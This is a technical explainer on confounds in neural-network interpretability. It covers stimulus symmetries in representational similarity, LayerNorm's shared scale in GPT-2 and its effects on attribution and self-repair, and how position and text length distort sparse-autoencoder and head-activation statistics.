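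But shuffling can't correct for the other two causes, shared inputs and shared dominant images. It destroys the match between images, which removes the similarity due to these causes from the shuffled scores. The real score is then far higher than the shuffled ones, and the difference looks like genuine similarity even after calibration.

### Networks that do the same thing but look different

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, May 2026) describes a problem that regressing out the inputs can't solve. In its simplest example, four neurons with preferred directions 90° apart encode a direction on a circle. Each response is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

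If the neurons' preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, inputs at 0° and 90° each activate a different neuron, and the dot product of the two responses is 0. If we rotate all the preferred directions by 45°, each input activates two neurons at about 0.71. One of these neurons responds to both inputs, so the dot product is 0.5. Both versions encode every direction perfectly, and the next layer can compensate for the rotation by rotating its weights.

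Regressing out the inputs doesn't change this difference. Rotating the whole circle preserves the similarities between inputs, so the input table is the same for both networks. If we average over all directions, the coefficient $\alpha$ is the same too. The correction then subtracts the same table from both networks' tables, and before the eigenvalue step the remainders differ by exactly as much as the original tables did. Each network has its own rotation, so the rotation isn't a common cause, and regressing out something the networks share can't remove it.

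The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, reconstruction error was unrelated to the rotation of the preferred directions (correlation 0.03). But CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference in their rotations grew (correlation −0.91).

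More neurons can reduce the problem. In the circle example, the dot product, scaled by the lengths of the responses, varies by 0.5 with four neurons but by about 0.025 with 16. However, training can leave a network with fewer distinct neurons than it started with. In one experiment, 15 neurons gradually aligned into four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity left only four neurons active. In pretrained vision models, including ResNet-18 and a small DINOv2, CKA also changed with the rotation of the images, but the study doesn't show that the rotated versions are equivalent for those models' tasks. The problem is still only a plausible risk for large models.

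Copies of neurons can cause the same error without any symmetry. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units is enough to make linear CKA approach zero for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks encode the same two independent features, which have equal variance. One network has 100 copies of the neuron for the first feature and one neuron for the second, and the other has the reverse. The total variances of the two features are 100 and 1 in one network and 1 and 100 in the other, so CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

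When the symmetry is known, a researcher could try every rotation of the inputs and keep the highest score. That would make the two circle networks match, but taking the maximum also raises the similarity expected by chance, so the shuffled comparisons would need the same search. The search could also discard a real difference. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that the rotation matters when the task itself treats some orientations differently, as recognizing upright objects might.

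## LayerNorm's shared scale in GPT-2

LayerNorm divides a token's residual-stream vector by a single number, so every component that writes to the token changes how much the others contribute after the division. Suppose two heads write perpendicular vectors of lengths 6 and 8. Their sum has length √(36 + 64) = 10. After LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the standard deviation is proportional to this length, so we can treat the length as the divisor. The second head's normalized contribution then has length 8/10 = 0.8. If we delete the first head, the divisor shrinks to 8 and the second head's normalized contribution grows by 25%, to 1, even though its output hasn't changed.

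The effect of deleting a vector also depends on the angle between the two. If they had a cosine of 0.5, their sum would have length 12.2, and deleting the first would raise the second's contribution by 52%. If the cosine were −0.5, the sum would have length 7.2, and deleting the first would lower the second's contribution by 10%.

The divisor is also a shared gain, so it can make independent activations correlate even when nothing is deleted from the model. In GPT-2 this effect is probably small at most tokens. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the standard deviation of the residual stream varies little, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. In the opening section's example, a gain that was either 1 or 3 produced a correlation of 0.44. If the gain varied by only 10% around its average, the correlation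 would be about 0.04. The shared scale is therefore a plausible source of distorted correlations mostly at unusual tokens. The documented problems arise when researchers delete parts of a model or estimate the effect of deleting them.

### Attribution with a fixed divisor

The last LayerNorm affects predictions most directly. After it, the unembedding matrix turns the normalized vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit among the components that wrote to the stream. Direct logit attribution does this by dividing each component's vector by the scale recorded in the normal run and then applying the unembedding.

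Suppose that, before the division, the vector of length 6 adds 10 to the correct token's score and the vector of length 8 adds 40. With a divisor of 10, the logit is 5, and direct logit attribution gives the two heads attributions of 1 and 4. But if we delete the first head, the divisor falls to 8 and the logit is 40/8, which is still 5, even though that head had an attribution of 1.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The attributions are a sensible way to divide the logit because they add up to it, unlike the effects of deletion, which are 0 for the first head and about 3.3 for the second. It would be a mistake to use an attribution to predict what happens without the head.

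Baroni and colleagues measured this forecast's error for the heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final stream, recomputed the scale, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the attribution. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. But subtracting a head's whole output is a drastic intervention, and the gap might be smaller for a replacement that changes the stream's length less.

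### Self-repair without a repairer

When researchers disable a head, the model often loses less than the head seemed to contribute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's attribution $A$, measured at the original scale:

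$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta A.$$

If the head's attribution falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel and only the final LayerNorm follows. The obvious explanation, that later heads or neurons compensate, therefore can't apply there.

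To see how LayerNorm can produce self-repair, let $r$ be the final stream, $u$ the unembedding direction of the correct token, and $S$ the scale. The logit is $r\cdot u/S$. Replacing the head's output changes the stream by $\Delta$ and the scale to $S'$, so the new logit is $(r+\Delta)\cdot u/S'$. Since $r\cdot u = S\cdot\text{logit}$ and $\Delta\cdot u = S\,\Delta A$,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta A.$$

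The first term amplifies the logit that the rest of the model already supported. In the two-head example, $S/S'$ is 1.25, the logit is 5 and $\Delta A$ is −1, so the change is 0.25 × 5 − 1.25 = 0. That counts as complete self-repair, although no other component's output changed. Even a ratio of 1.02 widens a logit difference of 10 between two tokens by 0.2, which is a good part of what many individual heads contribute.

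Replacing the head's output, rather than deleting it, can also shrink the scale, because the output of a head that supports the correct token usually points partly in the same direction as the outputs of other components that support it. An unrelated replacement lacks this alignment. If the head's output has length 6, the rest of the stream has length 8, and the cosine between them is 0.5, swapping the head's output for an unrelated vector of length 6 shortens the stream from 12.2 to 10, and deleting it shortens the stream to 8. If the two vectors were at right angles, the stream's length would be 10 both before and after the swap.

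Rushing and Nanda's measurements fit this. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's attribution was highest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, on 99% when they replaced the head's output with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token.

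They estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's attribution on such tokens, but this figure is unreliable. They added up the changes in all later heads and feed-forward blocks, and assigned the rest of the self-repair to the scale. They then divided this remainder by the head's attribution on each token and limited the result to between 0 and 100% before averaging, because a few extreme ratios would otherwise dominate the average. Replacing negative values with 0 biases the average upward. If the true share were 60% on half of the tokens and −60% on the other half, the true average would be 0, but the limited average would be 30%.

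The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the head's attribution. If a head has an attribution of 1 and the model recovers 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from the scale, LayerNorm accounts for 30% of the attribution but half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda offer the number only as a rough guide. The derivation and the last-layer heads leave little doubt that the effect exists, but its typical size is uncertain.

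Some self-repair comes from later components. A feed-forward neuron that normally cancels part of a head's output stops doing so when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's attribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether rescaling could explain the best-known example of backup heads. If a text says that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" with the help of three heads. Deleting all three lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. The team ranked the other 141 heads by how much more deleting each one mattered after the first three were deleted. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head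 with probability 0.941.

They then repeated the deletions with every normalization scale fixed at its value from the normal run. The probability rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero. Rescaling had made many uninvolved heads look slightly like backups, but it hadn't created the real backups.

### Neurons that act through the scale

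A component can also act through the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, in the last feed-forward block. They have large output weights but hardly affect any particular logit directly. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps the residual stream's 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit. Confidence neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This increases the stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm divides every coordinate by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

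Suppose the rest of the stream has length 8 and gives three candidate tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If a confidence neuron adds a vector of length 6 in a direction that the unembedding ignores, the divisor rises from 8 to 10 and the logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The probabilities are now 80%, 16% and 3%, so the same token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin.

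To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons of GPT-2 Small to their average value over 25,600 tokens and measured the change in loss, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons, the change in loss was much smaller with the scale fixed, and in some cases only a small fraction of it remained. They also found confidence neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

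One of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It activates, for example, after "Mes", where the model wrongly expects "otherapy". It also limits the model's confidence on repeated text, where the next token is often easy to predict. When researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average during the second pass, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%.

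Direct logit attribution would assign almost no effect to this neuron, because it holds the LayerNorm scale fixed and the neuron works only through that scale. The neuron is a common cause of every other component's normalized contribution at that token, but here the shared change is the neuron's function.

The scale can also take part in reasoning about evidence, as experiments on much smaller models show. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on triplets of symbols. In each triplet, one binary variable influences two others, each of which matches it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one effect makes the matching value of the cause 80% likely, and seeing two effects that agree makes it 94% likely, because the log-odds double.

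Attention in these models roughly averages the symbols, so two agreeing effects push the residual stream no further toward a value of the cause than one does. But the parts of the vectors that identify the individual variables partly cancel in the average, which makes the residual stream vector shorter. The final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which causes most of the increase in log-odds. Holding the scale at its value for a single effect would remove most of the model's response to the second effect.

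### Replacing LayerNorm with a constant

If the scale were constant, deleting one component could no longer rescale the others. But when Heimersheim replaced every scale in a trained GPT-2 Small with an average all at once, the loss became undefined or stayed above 20, compared with about 3 normally. Replacing the scales one at a time while continuing to train the model worked. After about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU, the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000. A control model that received the same training but kept LayerNorm reached 2.966.

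Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They kept LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned parameters, which are harmless because they amount to a linear map, and replaced only the standard deviation with its average over the tokens of a batch. They did this first for the normalizations before the feed-forward blocks, from the first layer to the last, then for those before the queries and keys, then for those before the values, and finally for the LayerNorm before the unembedding. A few training steps between removals let the loss recover. They also added a penalty that pushes the standard deviations at different positions toward a common value.

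The table compares the resulting models with controls. The last column shows results on text from The Pile, a more varied collection, excluding texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Loss with LayerNorm (control) | Loss without | Cost on OpenWebText | Cost on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
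| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss slightly, and longer training didn't eliminate the increase, so LayerNorm seems to give a slight lasting benefit. Heimersheim estimated that raising GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) repeated the removal in a model of similar size whose attention uses a variant of softmax. Replacing all 25 normalizations raised its loss by only 0.009.

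### What changed inside the models

Without LayerNorm, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to exactly 0. It had to, because once the last step is linear, crediting a component and subtracting it are the same calculation. The error in the control was 58%, so further training alone doesn't reduce it.

The confidence neurons also lost their effect. GPT-2 Medium's three strongest kept their large weights and still wrote in directions that the unembedding ignores. In the original model, fixing all three at their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither. This is good evidence that they affected the output only through the scale. However, they were already weaker in the control, so the fine-tuning itself caused part of the decline. In the original GPT-2 XL, fixing the top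 three shifted confidence in the opposite direction.

The first token's vector also stopped being unusually long. In the original GPT-2 Medium, its norm jumps in layer 3 from about 500 to 3,600, which is close to ten times the norm of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers. The penalty encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty. A constant divisor would pass a vector of norm 3,600 to the next block at full size, so training strongly favors shortening it.

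Attention sinks mostly remained, as they did in the DynamicTanh models. The sink rate fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, perhaps because GPT-2 can also form sinks through its query bias. The 55.3% comes from the original model rather than the control, so the extra training may explain part of the drop.

### Attribution patching didn't improve

In activation patching, researchers run a model on a misleading prompt, replace one activation with its value from a correct prompt, and measure how far the output moves back toward the correct answer. This takes one run per activation. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly.

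Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not reduce the errors in this estimate, though many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for them. LayerNorm ignores changes in a vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero even when a large replacement would matter. Baroni and colleagues tested LayerNorm's effect on the error with 480 prompts like the one about Mary and John, replacing the residual stream before each block. Compared with the control, the average improvement across layers without LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

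The remaining errors must come from other non-linear steps, and the obvious candidates are softmax and the neurons' activation functions. The test covers only one task, one small model and one place in the network, so LayerNorm could still matter elsewhere. But the result shows that a shared driver isn't necessarily to blame for errors just because it is known to affect everything.

### Why the new models are overconfident

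GPT-2 Medium became more certain of its predictions without LayerNorm, and less justifiably so. The average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but the confidence interval next to it runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

Losing the confidence neurons is one likely reason. Disabling the top three in the GPT-2 Small control made its entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, so disabling these neurons doesn't reproduce the whole change.

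*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) suggests that removing the final LayerNorm can also make the logits grow during training. With a final LayerNorm, lengthening the vector that enters it doesn't change the logits, so it doesn't lower the loss. Without one, the model can lower its loss by scaling up all the logits whenever the correct token has the highest logit. For example, doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 raises the first token's probability from 87% to 98%. In small models trained on children's stories, logits grew rapidly after the final normalization was removed, and a penalty that tied the scale to a fixed target largely stopped this. Baroni and colleagues' penalty only makes positions similar to each other, so the overall scale can still drift.

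GPT-2 XL is a less clear case. Its average entropy without LayerNorm was 2.38, between the original's 2.40 and the control's 2.36, so on average it was no more confident than ordinary fine-tuning would have made it. But its mean loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 texts caused this increase. They contain formatting characters, or combinations of them, that did not appear in its fine-tuning data, and its loss on some individual tokens exceeded a million.

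LayerNorm prevents such losses because it gives every final vector about the same length, which limits the size of the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues removed the normalization from GPT-2 XL more gradually, using their fixed target, and got a loss of 2.65 on the same collection. When they kept only the final LayerNorm, the loss was 2.53.

### Freezing the scale or removing it

Researchers who want to keep the original model usually hold the scale fixed instead. Rushing and Nanda recommend this during deletions, or at least not replacing what is deleted with zeros. "Freezing" the scale can mean replacing each scale with an average over many tokens, which broke GPT-2, or reusing the scales recorded for the same text. The second method leaves the output exactly as it was unless something is also deleted.

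| | Recorded scales held fixed | LayerNorm removed by training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original | Changed |
| Scale | Still differs between tokens | One constant per normalization |
| Deleting a part rescales the others | No | No |
| Tokens still have different shared gains | Yes | No |
| Confidence neurons | Active, but deletion tests miss them | Disabled |

The fourth row matters for correlations. A small recorded scale still makes all of a token's normalized activations larger together, so holding the scale fixed during an intervention does not remove the resulting correlation across tokens. To remove it, a researcher would have to multiply each token's normalized activations by that token's scale, or use a model in which the scale is constant.

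Running a deletion experiment twice, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed, is more informative than running either version alone, because the difference between the results shows how much of the effect passed through the scale. That part was mostly noise for the backup heads and most of the effect for the confidence neurons.

A model retrained without LayerNorm is weaker evidence about the original. Its low loss shows that a network with nearly the same abilities can work without per-token scaling, but the original may still use it. Heimersheim infers that treating LayerNorm as linear probably hides no important behavior, but leaves open whether findings about the new model carry over to the original. Some seem to, since activation patching gave similar patterns in the original GPT-2 Small, the control and the model without LayerNorm, and the same neurons had the weights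 typical of confidence neurons in all three.

Findings that depend on certainty, the first token's length or the scale itself are unlikely to transfer from the retrained model to the original. Other findings can be checked directly by repeating the key deletion in the original model with its recorded scales held fixed. If the result agrees, the retrained model made the mechanism easier to find, but the evidence for it comes from the original weights.

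## Position and length as shared drivers of features and scores

Every token in a text has a position, and a transformer's activations depend on it at every layer. Attention by itself ignores word order: without a causal mask or some added signal, shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Position enters the network by three routes:

- BERT and GPT-2 have a learned vector for each position, known as a position embedding, and add it to the token's vector before the first layer.
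- Most current models use rotary encoding, or RoPE. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. At 10° per position, tokens 5 and 7 differ by 20°, and so do tokens 105 and 107.
- The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, and the hundredth token to 100 tokens.

The mask alone can supply some information about position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes this to the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors. Averaging is another possible source. A head's output vector gets shorter as the head spreads its attention over more tokens, so the outputs of two such heads shrink together over the course of any text, regardless of its content. But the mask only partly replaces a positional encoding. In *On the Emergence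 of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), a model with a mask and no encoding could learn to favor the beginning of a sequence but no other part.

Any two activations that rise or fall with position tend to be correlated. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with position and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The strength of the positional signal depends on a model's design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared small models that differed in attention windows and use of RoPE. They gave each model a list of 20 objects in lettered boxes and trained a linear classifier to read an object's place in the list from its residual-stream vector. Accuracy was 94.8% with full attention and RoPE in every layer, and 91.6% when half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens. It fell to 82.7% when the layers with full attention also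 had no RoPE. Guessing would give 5%, so even the last model retained a lot of positional information.

### Positional outliers in BERT and RoBERTa

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) gave an early example of position distorting similarity scores. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 holds the largest value in every token's vector and in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth position on. In BERT, coordinate 557 holds the smallest value in 96.6% of vectors, but it stands out only in the first position embedding. (Kovaleva and colleagues found BERT's outliers in coordinates 308 and 381, probably because they used a different version.) Luo and colleagues think LayerNorm spreads the BERT outlier to the other tokens, because LayerNorm uses the same learned parameters at every position.

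To test whether position embeddings cause the outliers, researchers trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without them. The normal version developed an outlier in coordinate 81, which held the largest value in 82.6% of vectors. The version without position embeddings had no such outlier, but its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so without position embeddings it had no information about word order. The outliers may be missing because the model had no positions, or because it learned so little. Both versions were trained on text with the same skewed word frequencies, so frequency alone can't produce these outliers.

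Their other evidence is weaker. They trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position and measured each coordinate's contribution by multiplying its value by its weight. The outliers contributed most. However, the classifier had no bias term, and early positions are more common because only long sentences have late ones. A large, nearly constant coordinate could serve as the missing bias and so contribute heavily even if it didn't vary with position.

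The outliers affect cosine similarity whatever the answer to this question. Setting them to zero brought the average cosine similarity between random tokens close to zero and raised self-similarity, and Timkey and van Schijndel later found much the same. BERT's best agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 0.586 to 0.631 on one standard dataset. Averaged GloVe vectors still did better than both models on four of the seven datasets, so outliers were only part of the problem. Trained classifiers did about equally well with and without the outliers.

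### Latents that fire at many tokens

Position also shows up in sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of learned directions. Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training encourages the autoencoder to use few latents at a time, but some still fire on 10% to 50% of tokens.

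Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents come from the language model or from the autoencoder's training in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of all its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents still formed.

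If the training procedure produced dense latents from any data, they should have come back in both cases. They didn't, so the model's activations do contain directions used at many tokens. But each dense latent doesn't necessarily match one thing the model represents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues point out that dense latents fire together so often that an autoencoder can reconstruct the same activations from mixtures of the model's own directions.

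They sorted the dense latents into six types, using a rough automatic test for each.

| Type | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering moves the model's continuation toward the expected topic in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
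| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores | Over 20% of the encoder vector lies in the ten weakest directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
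| Principal-component | The first principal component | Cosine above 0.75 |

These types cover less than half of the dense latents. In layer 25, 40% of the dense latents are nullspace latents. Some of these affect the model's confidence through the normalization scale, as confidence neurons do.

To find the position latents, the team projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's decoder vector and compared the results with the distance from the beginning of the text, from the last newline and from the last period. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, while those that track the beginning of the text occur throughout the model. Newlines and periods often occur together, so a latent that tracks one also correlates with the other. In one example, adding newlines purely for layout didn't affect a paragraph latent, which suggests that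 it tracks real paragraph breaks.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that position latents are dense because position is always useful for prediction. For instance, a period becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the opposite direction. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the autoencoder's training objective is enough to produce such pairs.

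The objective penalizes the total activity of the latents, none of which can be negative. Suppose the activations vary along a single line, with $x$ a token's position on it. The autoencoder adds the same constant $b$ at every token, so the latents have to supply the difference, with total activity $|x-b|$. The average of $|x-b|$ is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$.

If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value of $x$, the median is that value. All other tokens lie on one side of it, so one latent is enough. Otherwise, tokens lie on both sides, so the autoencoder needs two latents with opposite directions. At most half of the tokens can lie on either side of a median, which explains why these latents never fire on more than half of the tokens.

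For example, let $x$ be the position in a text of 1,024 tokens. The best constant is 512.5, so one latent fires in the first half of the text and the other in the second. Their combined activity averages 256, about half of what a single latent would average if the constant were 0.

Dorrell solved this case for an idealized autoencoder that always finds the best code, and real autoencoders don't always do this. But the account predicts that the pairs should disappear if latents can be negative, and Dorrell reports that they do. So the dense signal seems to come from the model, and the autoencoder seems to split it in two.

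### Statistics of which latents fire together

Position could distort measures of which latents fire together, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. The most common measure is φ, the Pearson correlation between two on-off variables. In the example above, exactly one of the two latents is on at any time, so φ is −1. A researcher might take them for two mutually exclusive concepts, even though both reflect a single variable in the model.

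Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 80% of tokens in the first half of every text and on 20% in the second half. Both fire on 50% of tokens overall. They fire together on 64% of tokens in the first half and 4% in the second, or 34% overall, instead of the 25% that independence predicts. This gives a φ of 0.36 over the whole text, although φ is 0 within each half.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses φ as evidence that a new training penalty makes latents represent more basic concepts. It notes that φ accounts for how often each latent fires, so a change in firing rates can't explain the result. This control is sensible, but it wouldn't remove a shared dependence on position, as the 0.36 shows. The comparison would still be fair if latents depend on position equally strongly with and without the penalty.

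Position creates much less correlation between sparse latents, at least when researchers measure it with φ. If two unrelated latents each fire on 2% of tokens in the first tenth of a text and on 0.2% elsewhere, their φ is only 0.008. But they fire together three times as often as independence predicts, so a researcher who uses the ratio of observed to expected co-firing would still see a strong link.

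Length can cause the same problem when researchers count by sentence instead of by token. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) marks a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold, then connects latents that are often present together. A long sentence gives every latent more chances to pass its threshold. If two independent latents each pass it on 2% of tokens, each is present in 18% of 10-token sentences and 55% of 40-token sentences. In an equal mix of the two sentence lengths, the correlation φ between the latents is 0.15 across sentences, although it is 0 across tokens. The paper first filters out latents that are irrelevant to its subject, which may remove many dense latents but wouldn't remove the effect of sentence length. It is unknown whether length affected the paper's graphs.

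### A score that grew with the length of the problem

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found a strong length effect in *CircuitLens* and adjusted for it. They wanted to choose mathematics problems for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B by how strongly each problem activates the attention heads that matter for reasoning. To find those heads, they disabled each of the model's 784 heads in turn and measured how much the loss rose on 50 olympiad-style problems and on 50 one-step arithmetic problems. They scored each head by its olympiad increase minus half its arithmetic increase, and kept 46 heads with consistently high scores.

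To compute a problem's raw score, Chen and colleagues took the length of each head's longest output vector at any token of the problem, then averaged these lengths over these 46 heads. Across 17,186 problems, the raw score had a correlation of 0.568 with the number of tokens.

The maximum of a set of values tends to grow with the size of the set, even if the values' distribution doesn't change. If a single value is below some level with probability $F$, then $n$ independent values are all below it with probability $F^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. For normally distributed values, the expected maximum is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean for 50 values, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Each doubling adds about 0.25, so a logarithm fits well.

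Averaging over heads makes the effect of length larger relative to random variation. The maximum of 100 such values has a standard deviation of 0.43, so for one head the difference of 0.50 between problems of 50 and 200 tokens is only slightly larger than the random variation. Averaging over 46 independent heads reduces that variation to 0.06 but leaves the difference unchanged. Real tokens and heads aren't independent, which weakens the effect, but a score that pools many maxima will still be sensitive to length.

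Chen and colleagues removed the length effect by residualization. They fitted a straight line that predicts the raw score from the logarithm of the number of tokens $n$ and kept the remainder:

$$\text{score} = \text{raw score} - \hat\beta_0 - \hat\beta_1 \log n.$$

The correlation with length fell from 0.568 to 0.013. The highest-scoring tenth of the problems also overlapped less with the longest tenth. The number of problems in both groups divided by the number in either fell from 0.286 to 0.057, where chance would give 0.053. The share of the highest-scoring problems that were also among the longest therefore fell from about 44% to about 11%. Using $n$ or $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the logarithm would have selected mostly the same problems.

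A correlation near zero doesn't rule out other effects of length. The maximum of 10 standard normal values has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for 100 values. Short problems may therefore scatter more widely around the fitted line, which would make them overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores. The overlap figures cover only the highest-scoring tenth, but the paper's main result concerns the lowest.

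### What the adjusted score still predicts

The adjusted score is a very weak predictor of difficulty. Chen and colleagues had the untrained model attempt 16,478 of the problems four times each. The score explained 1.57% of the variance in the model's success rate, while length alone explained 4.36%. The model succeeded slightly more often on problems with high adjusted scores (a rank correlation of 0.125) and less often on long ones (−0.209).

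These figures imply that the raw score had almost no correlation with success, about −0.02 by a rough calculation. The score combined a length part, which predicts failure, with a remainder that predicts success, and the two nearly cancel. Length, the common cause here, hid a weak relation between the score and success instead of creating one.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model on different tenths of the problems, with five runs for each. The lowest-scoring tenth worked best on three of the five main benchmarks, beating a random tenth by 2.0 points on grade-school problems, 2.9 on university-level science problems and 1.6 on olympiad problems. The highest-scoring tenth beat the random tenth by 0.4, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the same benchmarks. A smaller model did better with the highest-scoring tenth, and there was no clear difference when all the problems came from a narrower collection.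 None of the 58 training runs used problems selected by length or by the raw score, so it isn't clear whether the adjustment improved the selection.

### Is length a nuisance or part of difficulty?

The case for removing length is that it can raise the score even if the heads respond in the same way. For example, adding an irrelevant paragraph to a problem gives each head more chances to reach a high value. Length is also easy to measure directly, so there would be little reason to use 46 carefully chosen heads to compute a score that mostly reflects it.

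But long problems are harder for this model. They may contain more conditions to track, which may make the reasoning heads respond more strongly. If so, length is a mediator between difficulty and head activity, and regressing it out removes part of what the score was meant to capture. The regression can't separate this effect from the effect of taking a maximum over more tokens, because it removes everything that length predicts.

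Two other measurements could help show whether long problems engage the heads more or score higher only because they contain more tokens. Researchers could add irrelevant text to the same problems and see how much the raw score rises. They could also take each head's maximum over a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens, which removes the advantage of length. If that maximum still rose with problem length, long problems would be engaging the heads more.

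I think adjusting for length is right when choosing training data, because the heads are useful there only if they add information that length doesn't already provide.

 The adjusted score then measures activity relative to other problems of the same length, not the total amount of reasoning a problem requires.

### Randomized and matched controls

Researchers who write their own inputs can prevent a feature from correlating with position. Enouen and Galhotra also trained classifiers to identify which object was in each box, and placed the objects in random order in every prompt. If the hat had always come first, a classifier could have identified it from its position alone. With random placement, accuracy was still about 99% in all their models, so the vectors must encode the object's identity.

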